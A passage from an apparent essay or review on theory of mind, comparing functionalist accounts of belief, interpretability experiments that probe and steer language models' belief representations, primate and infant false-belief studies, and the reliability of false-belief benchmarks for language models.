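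The role has to be this elaborate because a belief doesn't determine behaviour by itself. The same belief could lead Ann to open the drawer or to stand in front of it, depending on what she wants. The rule that people look for things where they last left them would correctly predict what Ann does when she wants to drive, but it takes no account of her wish to hide the key.

### Any system with the role, or only human-like ones?

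Functionalists disagree about how much detail the role should include. On a coarse version, everyday psychology defines the role, roughly as in the list above, and any system with a state that plays this role attributes a belief to Ann. On a more demanding version, called psychofunctionalism, scientific psychology defines the role, which may then include details of human processing that everyday descriptions leave out.

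Consider a program that keeps a table with a row for each person, including Ann, and a column for each object. It changes an entry in a person's row only when that person sees or hears something, and it consults a second table of what each person wants. On the coarse version of functionalism, this program represents Ann's belief. On the demanding version, whether it does depends on how people represent each other's beliefs. If people do this by imagining themselves in Ann's position, the program is doing something else. People also tend to let their own knowledge bias their guesses about what others know, which this program would never do.

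Hu and colleagues distinguish matching people's answers from matching their computations, and coarse functionalism falls between the two. It requires a program to give the right answers and its entries to change and combine in the right way, but the program doesn't have to work as people do. The demanding version suits researchers who want a model to explain human mentalising. The coarse version seems the better standard for deciding whether a machine understands people at all, because the demanding one could exclude Block's friendly Martians merely for having unfamiliar psychology.

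### The man in the room

The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program, even the right one, is never enough by itself for understanding. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he imagined himself in a room where people outside pass him notes in Chinese, a language he can't read. An English rulebook tells him which characters to send back, and his replies are as good as a Chinese speaker's. He is doing by hand what a computer would do if it passed the Turing test in Chinese, but he understands no Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the argument counts especially against functionalists who treat minds as information-processing systems.

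The argument applies directly to understanding other people. If a note tells the story of Ann and asks where she will look, Searle copies the characters for "in the drawer" without knowing that Ann is in the story.

Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, explains why Searle's argument is harder to dismiss than ordinary doubts about other minds. Normally nobody can check whether another thing has a mind, because nobody can be that thing. But if understanding comes from running the program, whatever runs it, then Searle must understand when he runs it, and he can report that he doesn't.

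Functionalists usually answer Searle with the systems reply. They say Searle is only one part of the room, as a processor is only one part of a computer, and the whole system, including the rulebook and the notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say his head would then contain two sets of states, and the states producing the Chinese answers would not pass information to the states he reports on in English. Harnad accepts that this is logically possible but calls it "spooky stuff". If we taught someone who knows no mathematics to solve quadratic equations by rote, we wouldn't suppose that a second person in their head had learned algebra.

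The reply is less mysterious when we consider the role Ann's belief plays. If the system has a record, on paper or in Searle's memory, that appears when Ann puts the key in the drawer, disappears when Tom rings her, and combines with a record of her wishes to produce the answer, then the system keeps track of what Ann believes. We don't have to imagine a second person. If the rulebook is only a copy of Block's tape, there is no such record, and a functionalist can agree with Searle about that room.

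This answer doesn't show that the system experiences understanding, and Harnad wants to know whether there is anybody in there to have experiences. But working out what Ann thinks may not require an experience of doing so. For mentalising in that sense, the systems reply seems to me stronger than Searle's rejoinder.

### Words and the things they are about

A record might function just like a belief about Ann's key and still seem to have nothing to do with keys. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* includes a robot reply to Searle. According to this reply, the program would understand if it controlled a robot that could see and handle things.

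The philosopher Donald Davidson used a similar idea against the Turing test in his 1990 essay "Turing's Test". He argued that a machine thinks only if it means something by its answers. To find out what a speaker means, an interpreter must be able to observe what in their shared world causes the speaker's words, and a judge who sees only typed text can't do this.

*Davidson on Turing* (2005) calls this reasoning fallacious, while accepting that a causal connection to a thing is sometimes part of having a concept of it. John's thoughts are about Bob rather than Bob's exact double partly because John's causal connection is to Bob. Similarly, a machine with no connection to Ann's key might be unable to think about that key, but this doesn't show that it can't think about anything.

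Harnad's version of the objection is more general. He argues that symbols can't get their meaning only from other symbols and from what readers see in them, so a machine needs direct dealings with the things its words are about. He therefore ranks Turing tests by how much of a person the candidate has to match:

| Level | What the candidate must match |
|---|---|
| t1 | A fragment of what people can do, such as playing chess |
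| T2 | Everything people can do by exchanging written messages |
| T3 | Everything people can do in the physical world as well |
| T4 | The internal workings of the human body and brain as well |
| T5 | Every physical detail, including the materials |

Harnad requires a T2 candidate to keep up a correspondence for a lifetime, so a five-minute game is far too short. He also thinks letter-writing draws on the abilities T3 tests. A correspondent might enclose a blue object and ask for comments, which a computer without sensors could not give.

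He considers T3 decisive and doubts that we should demand more. In his thought experiment, nine friends of forty years turn out to be man-made, three each at T3, T4 and T5. He thinks nobody could justify taking away the civil rights of the three at T3, whose insides are least like ours. The same reasoning also counts against requiring human-like processing before crediting a machine with theory of mind.

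A functionalist can accept much of this, because the role of a belief about a key can include causal relations to actual keys. The disagreement is about how direct those relations must be. Most people are connected to Julius Caesar only through books, and a language model is similarly connected to keys through the writing of people who have handled them. Harnad could answer that people understand books about Caesar because they have met other people and seen real knives, whereas a model trained only on text has no first-hand experience to build on. The comparison with Caesar doesn't remove that difference. Models that process images now have some contact with the world beyond text, but processing a photograph of a key is very different from using one.

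The objection has less force for beliefs about the conversation itself. When the judge admits inventing the dentist and says that the other witness doesn't know, that message causes the witness to represent who knows what. A witness could therefore be well placed to know who believes the dentist story, even if poorly placed to know what soup is like.

### Reading a belief out of a model

Researchers can check whether a language model has states that play parts of this role. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. Components within the layers called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

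A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from these activations. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used probes on Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. A statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" followed the story. The researchers trained some probes to predict whether the statement was true and others to predict whether Noor would think it true.

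Probes on many attention heads could predict whether the statement was true. For Noor's belief, most probes did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) similarly reports that probes on many heads could predict a character's belief in models that process images and video.

Decoding a belief from a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Botanists can read past droughts from tree rings, but the rings don't control when the tree drops its leaves. Researchers also train the probe that does the decoding, so it may pick up a pattern that plays no part in producing the model's answers. To find out whether a state has the right effects, they have to change it and see what happens.

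### Changing the belief

Zhu and colleagues did this by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern of numbers to the model's activations while it runs. They pushed selected attention heads in the direction that their probes associated with "the character believes this, but it is false". Mistral's accuracy on false belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while pushes in random directions left it at 33%.

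Part of that gain could be a bias towards whichever answer contradicts the facts, since accuracy on true belief questions fell from 95% to 85%. But a simple bias wouldn't explain why the share of stories for which Mistral got both versions right also rose, from 31% to 58%. The result was weaker in DeepSeek-7B, another small model, where accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74% but the share with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%.

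Steering shows that a direction matters, but not exactly what it represents. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) came closer to identifying what is represented in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* by copying activations from one story into another. In one story, for example, Bob fills a jar with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, Llama-3-70B answers "coffee". In a second story, Carla goes first and fills her cup with tea.

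The researchers copied the activations at the final token of the second story into the first. When they did this after layer 56, the answer became "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the activations contained the answer itself. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the answer became "beer", which is wrong in both stories. At those layers the activations seem to hold a pointer, roughly "the drink that came first", which leads to Carla's tea in the second story and Bob's beer in the first.

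A model could use such pointers only to remember who poured what. The evidence about belief comes from sentences that say who can see whom. If Bob can't see what Carla does, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what he believes is in her cup. Prakash and colleagues replaced the activations for that sentence with those from a story in which the character could see, and the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. This worked between layers 10 and 23. So the model's internal record of what a character can see helps cause the belief it attributes, as the role of Ann's belief requires. The researchers caution that their results describe computations, not conscious reasoning. They also used only stories that the model already answered correctly, so their experiments explain its correct answers without measuring how often it gives them.

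### Keeping the belief apart from the facts

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how models keep a character's belief separate from the facts, using pairs of sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models stored both colours in the same kind of place, which the researchers call a slot. Another component, which they call a router, selected the believed or the real colour when the model reached the question.

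Removing the router for beliefs from the model OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy on belief questions from 95.6% to zero. Removing the router for reality cut its accuracy on questions about the facts from 100% to 2.2%. Removing the router for the other kind of question, or a random component of the same size, made almost no difference.

The study also shows how probes can mislead about where a model separates belief from reality. From the activations at the colour word, a probe could classify the colour as believed or real with perfect accuracy. But the slot there did not select between the two, since changing it altered answers about reality almost as much as answers about belief.

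Copying activations can also mislead, because it can push an answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless describes it as a way to make "definitive causal claims". The removal experiment is valuable because it disrupts the model's ordinary processing without adding anything from another story.

Anna's belief was easy to identify because the text stated it. In other items, the text said only which of two painters an observer had seen, and the model had to work out what colour the observer thought the cup was. When the researchers changed which painter the observer saw, Qwen2.5-7B's answer changed in 99% of cases.

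### Beliefs, photographs and Python

A component that separates beliefs from facts needn't be specific to beliefs. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), reports that a router trained on one kind of context also controls others. The same mechanism separates what is true from what somebody believes, what a painting shows, what was true yesterday and what might have been.

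Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found something similar for false beliefs. In one story, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. In a second version, somebody photographs the truck before Bob moves it. The third version is a few lines of Python code that copy a list and then change the original. Alice's belief, the photograph and the copied list all keep an old value after the truck moves or the original list changes.

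In Qwen2.5-14B, largely the same heads handled this mismatch each time. The correlation between the heads' effects was 0.90 for beliefs and code, and 0.76 for beliefs and photographs. The researchers then steered 22 of the heads that mattered for beliefs and measured the effect in logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities for its next word. On questions about beliefs, a direction calculated from the belief stories shifted the answer by 20.9 logits, one from photographs by 23.2, and one from Python code by 15.6.

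People seem to process the two cases differently. Sahin and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which one region, the right temporoparietal junction, responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs, although some studies question how specialised it is. Functionalists could therefore disagree about this model. If theory of mind requires human-like processing, and human processing includes a specialised system for minds, the fact that heads which track beliefs also track photographs counts against the model. On the coarse version, this overlap doesn't matter.

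A coarse functionalist should worry instead that the experiment tests too little of a belief's role. An outdated photograph has a much smaller role than a belief, because it doesn't combine with desires to guide action. Heads that detect a mismatch can help a model say where Alice thinks the truck is, but she always wants to find it, so the experiment can't show whether the model would combine the same belief with a different desire. Sahin and colleagues also didn't test beliefs that change more than once. They say that their results don't establish whether the models mentalise, and that the models may have other, belief-specific circuits that the experiments missed.

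### From a representation to an action

There is weaker evidence for the part of the role in which a representation of somebody else affects the system's own choices. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three language models play repeated games against an opponent who chose between two moves with fixed probabilities. Probes estimated these probabilities from the activations more accurately than the models did when asked. But the models made poor use of this information, and in about 95% of games they earned less than they would have with the best response to the decoded estimate. When the researchers steered the activations towards a different estimate, the model's choices moved in the expected direction in only about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

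Estimating how often somebody picks a move is not the same as attributing a belief to them. A probe that had only the record of past moves did nearly as well, so the models may have been doing little more than counting. But the gap between having information and acting on it would be just as serious for Ann's belief. A system could answer every question about where she thinks the key is and still, when trying to help her, fail to tell her about the jar.

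None of these experiments took place during a conversation with a judge. Outside researchers can't run them on GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, because OpenAI doesn't release those models' activations. They could run them on Llama-3.1-405B, which passed as human in San Diego and which Prakash and colleagues also studied. A researcher could replay one of its games, change the activations that record what the judge has told each witness, and see whether the model's next reply changed to match.

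## How do researchers tell mentalising from behaviour reading in animals and infants?

Researchers have to judge from behaviour whether an animal or an infant mentalises, because they can't ask a chimpanzee or a baby the soup question, or copy states from one chimpanzee's brain into another's as they can with a language model. They have argued for almost fifty years about how to make that judgement. The main alternative they have to rule out is behaviour reading, which means predicting what others do from visible cues and past patterns without attributing mental states to them.

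### Sarah's photographs

Premack and Woodruff tested a 14-year-old chimpanzee called Sarah. They showed her videotapes of a man in a cage struggling to get bananas that hung too high or lay outside the bars. They paused each tape near the end and gave her two photographs, one of which showed the man solving the problem, for example by stepping onto a box. The trainer left the room while she chose, so he couldn't give her hints. Sarah picked the solution in 21 of 24 trials. All three mistakes were on one problem, in which the man had to take heavy blocks off a box before he could move it. Later she chose a key for a man locked in a cage and a burning wick for one shivering beside a broken heater.

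Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah attributed a purpose to the man, and knowledge of how to achieve it. They also considered simpler explanations. She might have seen similar events before and picked the picture that completed the sequence, or she might have imagined herself in the cage and picked what she would do. To test the second explanation, they filmed the banana problems again with a man they called Bill, whom Sarah didn't seem to like, and offered her photographs of mishaps as well as solutions. With Keith, her favourite trainer, she chose the good outcome eight times out of eight. With Bill she chose it only twice in eight, and one of her favourite alternatives showed him lying on the floor with the blocks strewn over him. So she wasn't simply choosing what she would do in the man's position, but she could have wished Bill ill without any idea of what he was thinking.

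In commentaries on the paper, Dennett and two other philosophers, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman, pointed out a more basic difficulty. Sarah and the man both know that keys open cages. When she picks the key, she may be thinking about what he believes or only about what opens cages, and nobody can tell which because his belief is true. Psychologists designed false belief tasks, such as the story of Sally and Anne, to separate these two possibilities.

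Apes did badly on false-belief tasks for decades. Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed the evidence thirty years after Premack and Woodruff's paper and concluded that chimpanzees understand others' goals and what others perceive and know, but that there was no evidence they understand false beliefs. Later experiments were more favourable, including the one in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017).

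### One result, two explanations

Sceptics had never accepted even the claims about perception and knowledge. In *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, Heyes (1998) reviewed studies of six kinds of behaviour, including imitation, deception and taking another's perspective. She argued that chance or a process without mental concepts could have produced each result.

Heyes used two imaginary chimpanzees, Al and Bert, to illustrate the difference between mentalising and behaviour reading. If Al has a theory of mind, he may judge that Bert sees a predator because it is daylight, Bert's eyes are open and nothing stands between Bert and the predator. Al then treats seeing as a further fact about Bert that explains why Bert runs away. But Al could also use these cues alone to predict that Bert will run, without judging that Bert sees anything.

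Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk made a similar argument about experiments in which chimpanzees compete for food. Low-ranking chimpanzees reliably avoid food that a dominant rival can see, or has seen, as Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015), in *The goggles experiment*, recount. A mentalising explanation might run like this:

1. The rival's eyes are open and nothing stands between them and the banana.
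2. So the rival sees the banana and knows where it is.
3. The rival wants bananas, so it will attack anyone who takes this one.

A rule-based explanation needs only what the chimpanzee can observe:

1. The rival's eyes are open and nothing stands between them and the banana.
2. Rivals attack chimpanzees that take food when there has been a clear line between the food and the rival's eyes.
3. So taking this banana will lead to an attack.

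Both explanations start from the same observation and predict that the chimpanzee will leave the banana alone. Povinelli and Vonk's version of the rule is called the "evil eyes hypothesis".

More experiments of the same kind don't settle whether an animal is mentalising or reading behaviour. No animal can observe another's seeing directly, so a mentalising chimpanzee must infer it from a visible cue, and a sceptic can always explain its behaviour by a rule based on the same cue. Tests of false belief have the same problem. In 2005 Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman suggested that infants who seem to understand false beliefs may just expect people to look for things where they last saw them.

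The rules for reading behaviour need not be crude. According to Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), sceptics accept that primates predict one another's actions from past experience, perhaps with the help of some specialised abilities. Heyes accepts that animals may draw inferences using abstract concepts, provided the concepts are about things like posture and position and not mental states. She doesn't think simplicity can decide the question, though a defender of mentalising might argue that one idea, "it sees", is simpler than a long list of rules. Instead, she proposed an experiment in which the two explanations lead to different predictions.

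### Heyes's goggles

The experiment has three stages:

1. A chimpanzee learns to put on two pairs of goggles, one with red rims and one with blue. It can see through one pair but not the other. For half the animals the red pair is the opaque one, and for the other half it is the blue pair. When somebody else wears them, the pairs differ visibly only in rim colour, and the chimpanzee never sees anybody else wear them at this stage.
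2. The chimpanzee watches two trainers. One leaves the room while a third person hides food in one of four containers. Each trainer then points to a container, and the chimpanzee gets a reward if it chooses the one indicated by the trainer who stayed.
3. When the chimpanzee has learned this, the researchers mix in some new trials. Both trainers now stay in the room, but each puts on a different pair of goggles while the third person hides the food.

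If the chimpanzee has the concept of seeing, it should trust the trainer whose goggles it could see through.

The chimpanzee can't work out which trainer that is from past observation of others. To learn a rule such as "people in red goggles point to the wrong place", it would have had to watch people in red goggles, and it never has. The trainers' behaviour gives no clue either, since both stay, wear goggles and point. The "evil eyes" rule doesn't help, because the line from eyes to food looks the same for both trainers. The chimpanzee's only useful information is its own experience of wearing the goggles, which helps only if it assumes that they affect the trainers in the same way.

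Heyes also considered that an animal might succeed for the wrong reason, such as avoiding anyone wearing the opaque pair because it disliked being in the dark. She proposed letting the aversion wear off, or adjusting the rewards until the animals were equally willing to wear both pairs. To check that only the rims distinguished the goggles, she would also try to train other chimpanzees to tell an opaque pair from a see-through pair with rims of the same colour, which they should be unable to do.

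### "Simply a Turing test"

In *Primate theory of mind is a Turing test*, a commentary on Heyes's paper, Mitchell and Anderson (1998) wrote that her experiment indicates that theory of mind is "simply a Turing test". They doubted that anybody could ever be sure whether an animal responds only to another's behaviour or to mental states it infers from that behaviour. They suggested that we may have to fall back on Turing's polite convention that everyone thinks, until someone's behaviour suggests otherwise.

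The goggles experiment, like the imitation game, relies on an outside observer who judges from behaviour, and no finite number of correct choices can prove what produced them. But a judge in a Turing test usually doesn't know what the witness has learned, so a good answer may be a memorised one, whereas Heyes controls what the animal has had a chance to learn. A chimpanzee that relies on rules about other individuals' behaviour should do no better than chance, and one that generalises from its own experience of seeing should choose correctly. Success would therefore be evidence of mentalising because the main rival explanation predicts failure, not because the chimpanzee resembles a human. The soup question has some of this strength, because the judge controls what each witness has heard.

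The polite convention is also less useful for apes than for people. It tells us how to treat others when nobody seriously doubts that they think, but researchers disagree about whether apes attribute mental states at all. Heyes assumes that mental states are real causes of behaviour. She notes that a behaviourist would find the question of whether apes attribute them incoherent or trivial, trivial because people readily describe almost every living thing as if it had a mind. Relying on the convention moves towards that trivial version of the question.

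Mitchell and Anderson's practical objections are stronger. They argue that only the animal's first choice in the goggles stage should count, since a reward, or the lack of one, could influence later choices. Heyes had planned to reward the animal on all of these trials or on none, which can't teach it which goggles to trust, though repeated unrewarded trials might well discourage it. If only the first choice counts, an animal that guesses has an even chance of passing, so the test would need many animals.

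They also point out that laboratory chimpanzees often meet people who know where something is without having watched anyone put it there. A chimpanzee could therefore understand that a trainer in opaque goggles can't see and still trust the trainer's pointing, so failing the test would not show that it lacked a theory of mind.

### Infants in blindfolds

Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks used the idea successfully with 18-month-olds in 2008, replacing the goggles with blindfolds. Some infants tried an ordinary blindfold, and others a trick one that looked opaque but was see-through when held close to the eyes. An adult then put on a blindfold and turned towards an object. Infants followed the adult's "gaze" less if their own blindfold had been opaque.

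In 2011 Atsushi Senju and colleagues combined the blindfolds with a false belief test. They gave 18 infants about five minutes' experience with opaque blindfolds and another 18 the same with trick ones. The infants, all about 18 months old, then watched a film in which a puppet put a toy in the left-hand of two boxes. An actor put on a blindfold, the puppet took the toy away, and the actor removed the blindfold. An eye tracker recorded where each infant looked just before the actor would have reached for a box.

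Infants who thought the actor couldn't see should expect her to reach for the left-hand box, because she wouldn't know that the toy had gone. Infants who thought she could see had no reason to expect either box. Of the infants who had worn the opaque blindfold, 14 out of 18 looked first towards the left, compared with 6 out of 18 of those who wore the trick one. Both groups watched the same film, so the actor's behaviour can't explain the difference. However, Senju and colleagues couldn't tell whether the infants attributed a false belief to the actor or only understood that she hadn't seen the toy go.

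Heyes suggested that the infants who had worn the opaque blindfold may have found it more distracting when it appeared in the film, and so have missed the puppet taking the toy away. They would then have looked towards the left-hand box because they themselves thought the toy was still in it, without mentalising or reading the actor's behaviour.

This is an example of what Heyes (2014), in *Submentalizing*, calls submentalising. She argues that general processes such as attention, memory and distraction can produce results that look like mentalising. Submentalising differs from behaviour reading, because an infant who missed the puppet's last move isn't applying a rule about how people behave. *Is submentalizing part of the genetic tool-kit of human social cognition?* explains that these processes work in the same way on people and objects. Heyes also thinks people learn to mentalise from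 adults, much as they learn to read, so she would not expect an 18-month-old to do it.

Researchers can test for submentalising by replacing the people with objects and checking whether the effect remains. They did this after a 2016 eye-tracking study in which apes seemed to anticipate what a man with a false belief would do, and concluded that the apes had not simply been responding to the kind of general cues Heyes had in mind.

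### Chimpanzees stealing bananas

Chimpanzees had failed an early version of the goggles test, in which experimenters wore buckets with opaque or see-through visors. Karg and colleagues ran two new experiments at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda.

In the first experiment, 25 chimpanzees spent eight minutes with a face mask that was either opaque or made of fly screen, which they could see through from close up. The experimenter then held a mask to her face and turned towards a target. The chimpanzees looked at the target in about 60% of trials, whichever mask they had experienced. Karg and colleagues suggest that following a gaze takes a chimpanzee so little effort that it may do so automatically.

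The second experiment used competition, because chimpanzees tend to do better when they compete than when they cooperate. Eighteen chimpanzees first learned that an experimenter would pull food away if she saw them reaching for it. They then chose between two boxes, one with an opaque lid and one with a fly-screen lid. The chimpanzees could see through the screen when the lids were open, but both lids looked opaque to them when closed. The experimenter could still see through the closed screen. To steal the food, a chimpanzee had to remember that the screen was see-through and work out that the experimenter would see its hand.

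The chimpanzees chose the opaque box about 56% of the time, or between 13 and 14 of the 24 trials, when guessing would give 12. The difference from chance was statistically significant, and the preference disappeared when the experimenter left the room. The chimpanzees could have learned the preference from the rewards, since the opaque box always yielded food and the other one didn't, but their choices did not improve between the first session and the second.

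The effect is small, and only some of the chimpanzees did better than chance. They also did no better when the other lid was plainly transparent, although they then didn't have to remember what the lid was like. If the task was close to the limit of what they can do, as Karg and colleagues think, we should expect a small effect. But the other experiment tested the same question and found no effect, so the two together are weaker evidence than the successful one alone.

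### Apes watching a film

In 2019 Kano, Krupenye and colleagues adapted the infant experiment for 47 apes (29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans) in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*. Each ape first saw a real barrier covered in white cloth. The cloth was opaque for some apes and see-through at close range for others, but the two kinds looked identical from a distance.

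The apes then watched a film made to hold their attention, in which a character dressed as an ape hides an object from a man. The man sees it go into one of two boxes and runs behind the barrier. While he is there, the ape-like character moves the object to the other box, then takes it out and leaves with it. The man comes back and reaches towards the midpoint between the boxes for six seconds.

Kano and colleagues measured how long each ape looked at each box during those six seconds. They scored each ape from 1 (it looked only at the box where the man last saw the object) to −1 (it looked only at the other box). Apes who had experienced the opaque barrier scored significantly above zero, but those who had experienced the see-through one did not. The 11 apes in the opaque group who had not taken part in the same version of the earlier study averaged 0.52, so they spent about 76% of their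 box-watching time on the box where the man last saw the object.

Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box during the reach, so the result depends on 13 animals in one group and 17 in the other. The groups did not differ in which box they looked at first, the measure that had distinguished Senju's two groups of infants. However, Kano and colleagues could answer Heyes's objection about distraction, because the two groups had paid equal attention to the barrier and to the object's movements.

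Sceptics can still adjust their rule. Perhaps apes expect a person to search for an object where he last had a clear line of sight to it, and the apes had learned from experience that one barrier blocks this line and the other does not. Kano and colleagues accept that their experiment can't rule this out. But in adjusting the rule, sceptics give up much of their original position. An ape that follows the new rule has learned how a barrier affects its own view, applied this to somebody else, and used it to predict what he will do. The sceptics now deny only that the ape thinks of him as having an experience of seeing.

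The result also doesn't show that apes represent beliefs the way adult humans do. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill have proposed that people have a simple system that records where someone last encountered an object, and a slower one that represents actual beliefs. The simple system can predict where Sally will look, but it would fail if she were mistaken about what an object is, for example if she took a sponge for a rock. Kano and colleagues recommend testing apes on this kind of mistake.

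### Repeating the experiments on hundreds of toddlers

Senju's film was based on one that Victoria Southgate and colleagues showed to two-year-olds in 2007. Their study had two versions. In one, the agent sees the toy reach its last box and misses only its removal, so a child who just looks where the toy last was will look in the right place. In the other, the agent also misses the move to the last box, so that child will look in the wrong place. Kano and colleagues report that by 2019 other laboratories had mostly reproduced the results of the first version but not the second.

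Senju used the first version, so a habit of looking where the toy last was could explain what the infants in the opaque group did, but not why the other group behaved differently. Kano and colleagues chose the second version for their apes because it is more demanding.

Some replications were more discouraging. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to reproduce the 2007 result with 48 two- and three-year-olds, and again with 78 children aged 25 months. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 children with the original film, and their team included two of the original researchers. Only about half the children looked towards the place where the agent was about to act, even when they could have predicted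 this without considering her beliefs. The film can't be used to test whether children predict actions from beliefs if it doesn't prompt them to predict actions at all.

ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant experiments across many laboratories, therefore designed a new film and started with an easier question, whether toddlers look in different places when an agent knows where something is and when she doesn't. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) report in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* that 703 adults made the distinction, but 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months did not make it in the predicted way. Zimmer, who worked on the project, writes in a doctoral dissertation that the toddlers correctly anticipated what a knowledgeable agent would do, but looked even more strongly towards the same place when the agent was ignorant and they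 should have had no preference.

Zimmer suspects that the film was the problem, since its timing differed between the two conditions and it may have been too demanding for the toddlers. Other studies have found that children of this age are sensitive to what people know. But *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months*, which measured infants' pupils, also found no sign that 18-month-olds correctly predicted an agent's action, whether her belief was true or false.

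Larger samples don't show why an infant looks longer at something, either. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) reviewed a decade of ManyBabies projects, several of which had found no effect or the opposite of the predicted one. They point out that infants may look longer out of surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that the usual tasks rarely distinguish between these.

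The ManyBabies toddlers didn't try on blindfolds, so their results don't directly contradict Senju's. But the results make it harder to rely on a difference in where two groups of 18 infants looked.

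## Do language models track beliefs, and do they act on what they infer?

Researchers can ask a language model where Sally will look for her sandwich, which they can't do with an ape or a one-year-old. But they can't control what the model has already learned, the way Heyes's goggles experiment does for a chimpanzee. The early dispute about language models was largely about how much their answers could show without that control.

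### The first high scores and the first failures

The best-known early result came from Michal Kosinski, who wrote 40 new false belief tasks. Some resemble the Sally and Anne story, and others involve a container with a misleading label. Each task also had three matched stories in which the character's belief was true, and a reversed version of each of the four stories. A model had to get all eight stories right to solve a task, so one that always named an object's old location would have solved none. GPT-3.5 (March 2023) solved 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 (June 2023) solved 75%, which Hu and colleagues describe as comparable to six-year-old children. In 2024, Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection.

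Other researchers changed the stories slightly and got very different results. In 2023 Tomer Ullman took the story about the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and made the bag transparent. A character looking at the bag can see the popcorn, so the label shouldn't mislead her, but a model that had passed the original task could still say she believed the bag held chocolate. Shapira and colleagues found similar failures across a wide set of tasks and concluded that shallow rules of thumb could explain the models' successes.

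Kosinski argued that either the models had theory of mind or the tests that psychologists had used on children for decades did not measure it. Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025), in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, report that Ullman avoids this choice by accepting the tests as valid for people while remaining sceptical of a model that passes them. Hu and colleagues give the same answer about the robot that passes the mirror test.

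### What a pass or a failure is worth

Hu and colleagues identify two threats to the construct validity of these tests, meaning whether they measure theory of mind at all. One, which they call "training away", arises because companies keep updating closed models such as GPT-4, and the new training data may include the items that researchers used to expose the previous version. A model that failed the transparent bag test in 2023 might pass today because it has learned that test item, even if it handles beliefs the same way as before. A published item therefore becomes weaker evidence as it gets older, and a rising score on an old test is hard to interpret.

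Failures are also hard to interpret, because an item designed to trick a model usually requires more than theory of mind. To answer the question about the transparent bag, a model has to notice the word "transparent", work out that the popcorn is visible from outside, and then work out what the character believes. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that traced many errors of this kind to the models' weak grasp of the physical world rather than to a failure to represent beliefs. A model that has learned only from text has no visual experience of transparent objects, so it may get the character's belief wrong because of a mistake in an earlier step.

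Contaminated training data can make models look better at mentalising than they are, and trick items can make them look worse. Better controls help with both problems. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on a balanced set of 192 variants of the false belief task, because earlier studies had contaminated training data and inconsistent controls.

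Another approach is to ask about the same beliefs in several ways and give credit only if every answer is right. The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports that GPT-4 scored 12.3 on this measure in 2023. GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. People scored 87.5. The models did better when asked what one person believes than when asked to list everyone who fits a description, while people did about equally well on every version of the question. If a model worked out who knows what and then answered from that, its answers should mostly be right or wrong together, so the uneven results suggest that models sometimes rely on the form of the question.

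Language models have nevertheless improved greatly since 2023, partly because some now work through a problem at length before answering. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) concludes that this reasoning makes their performance on such tasks more robust.

### Questions that look deeper than they are

Some of the most impressive scores came from nested questions, such as where Ann thinks Tom thinks the key is. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Street and colleagues in which GPT-4 did better than people on sixth-order inferences. But a question can contain many levels of belief and still be easy. If Ann, Tom and Bob all see the key go into the drawer, and all see each other watching, then Ann thinks Tom thinks Bob thinks it is in the drawer. Anyone who remembers the key going into the drawer can answer correctly.

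You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, therefore measure a question's effective order. They split a nested question into its successive parts, find the latest event that settles each part, and count the different events:

r = |{s₁, s₂, …, sₖ}| ≤ k

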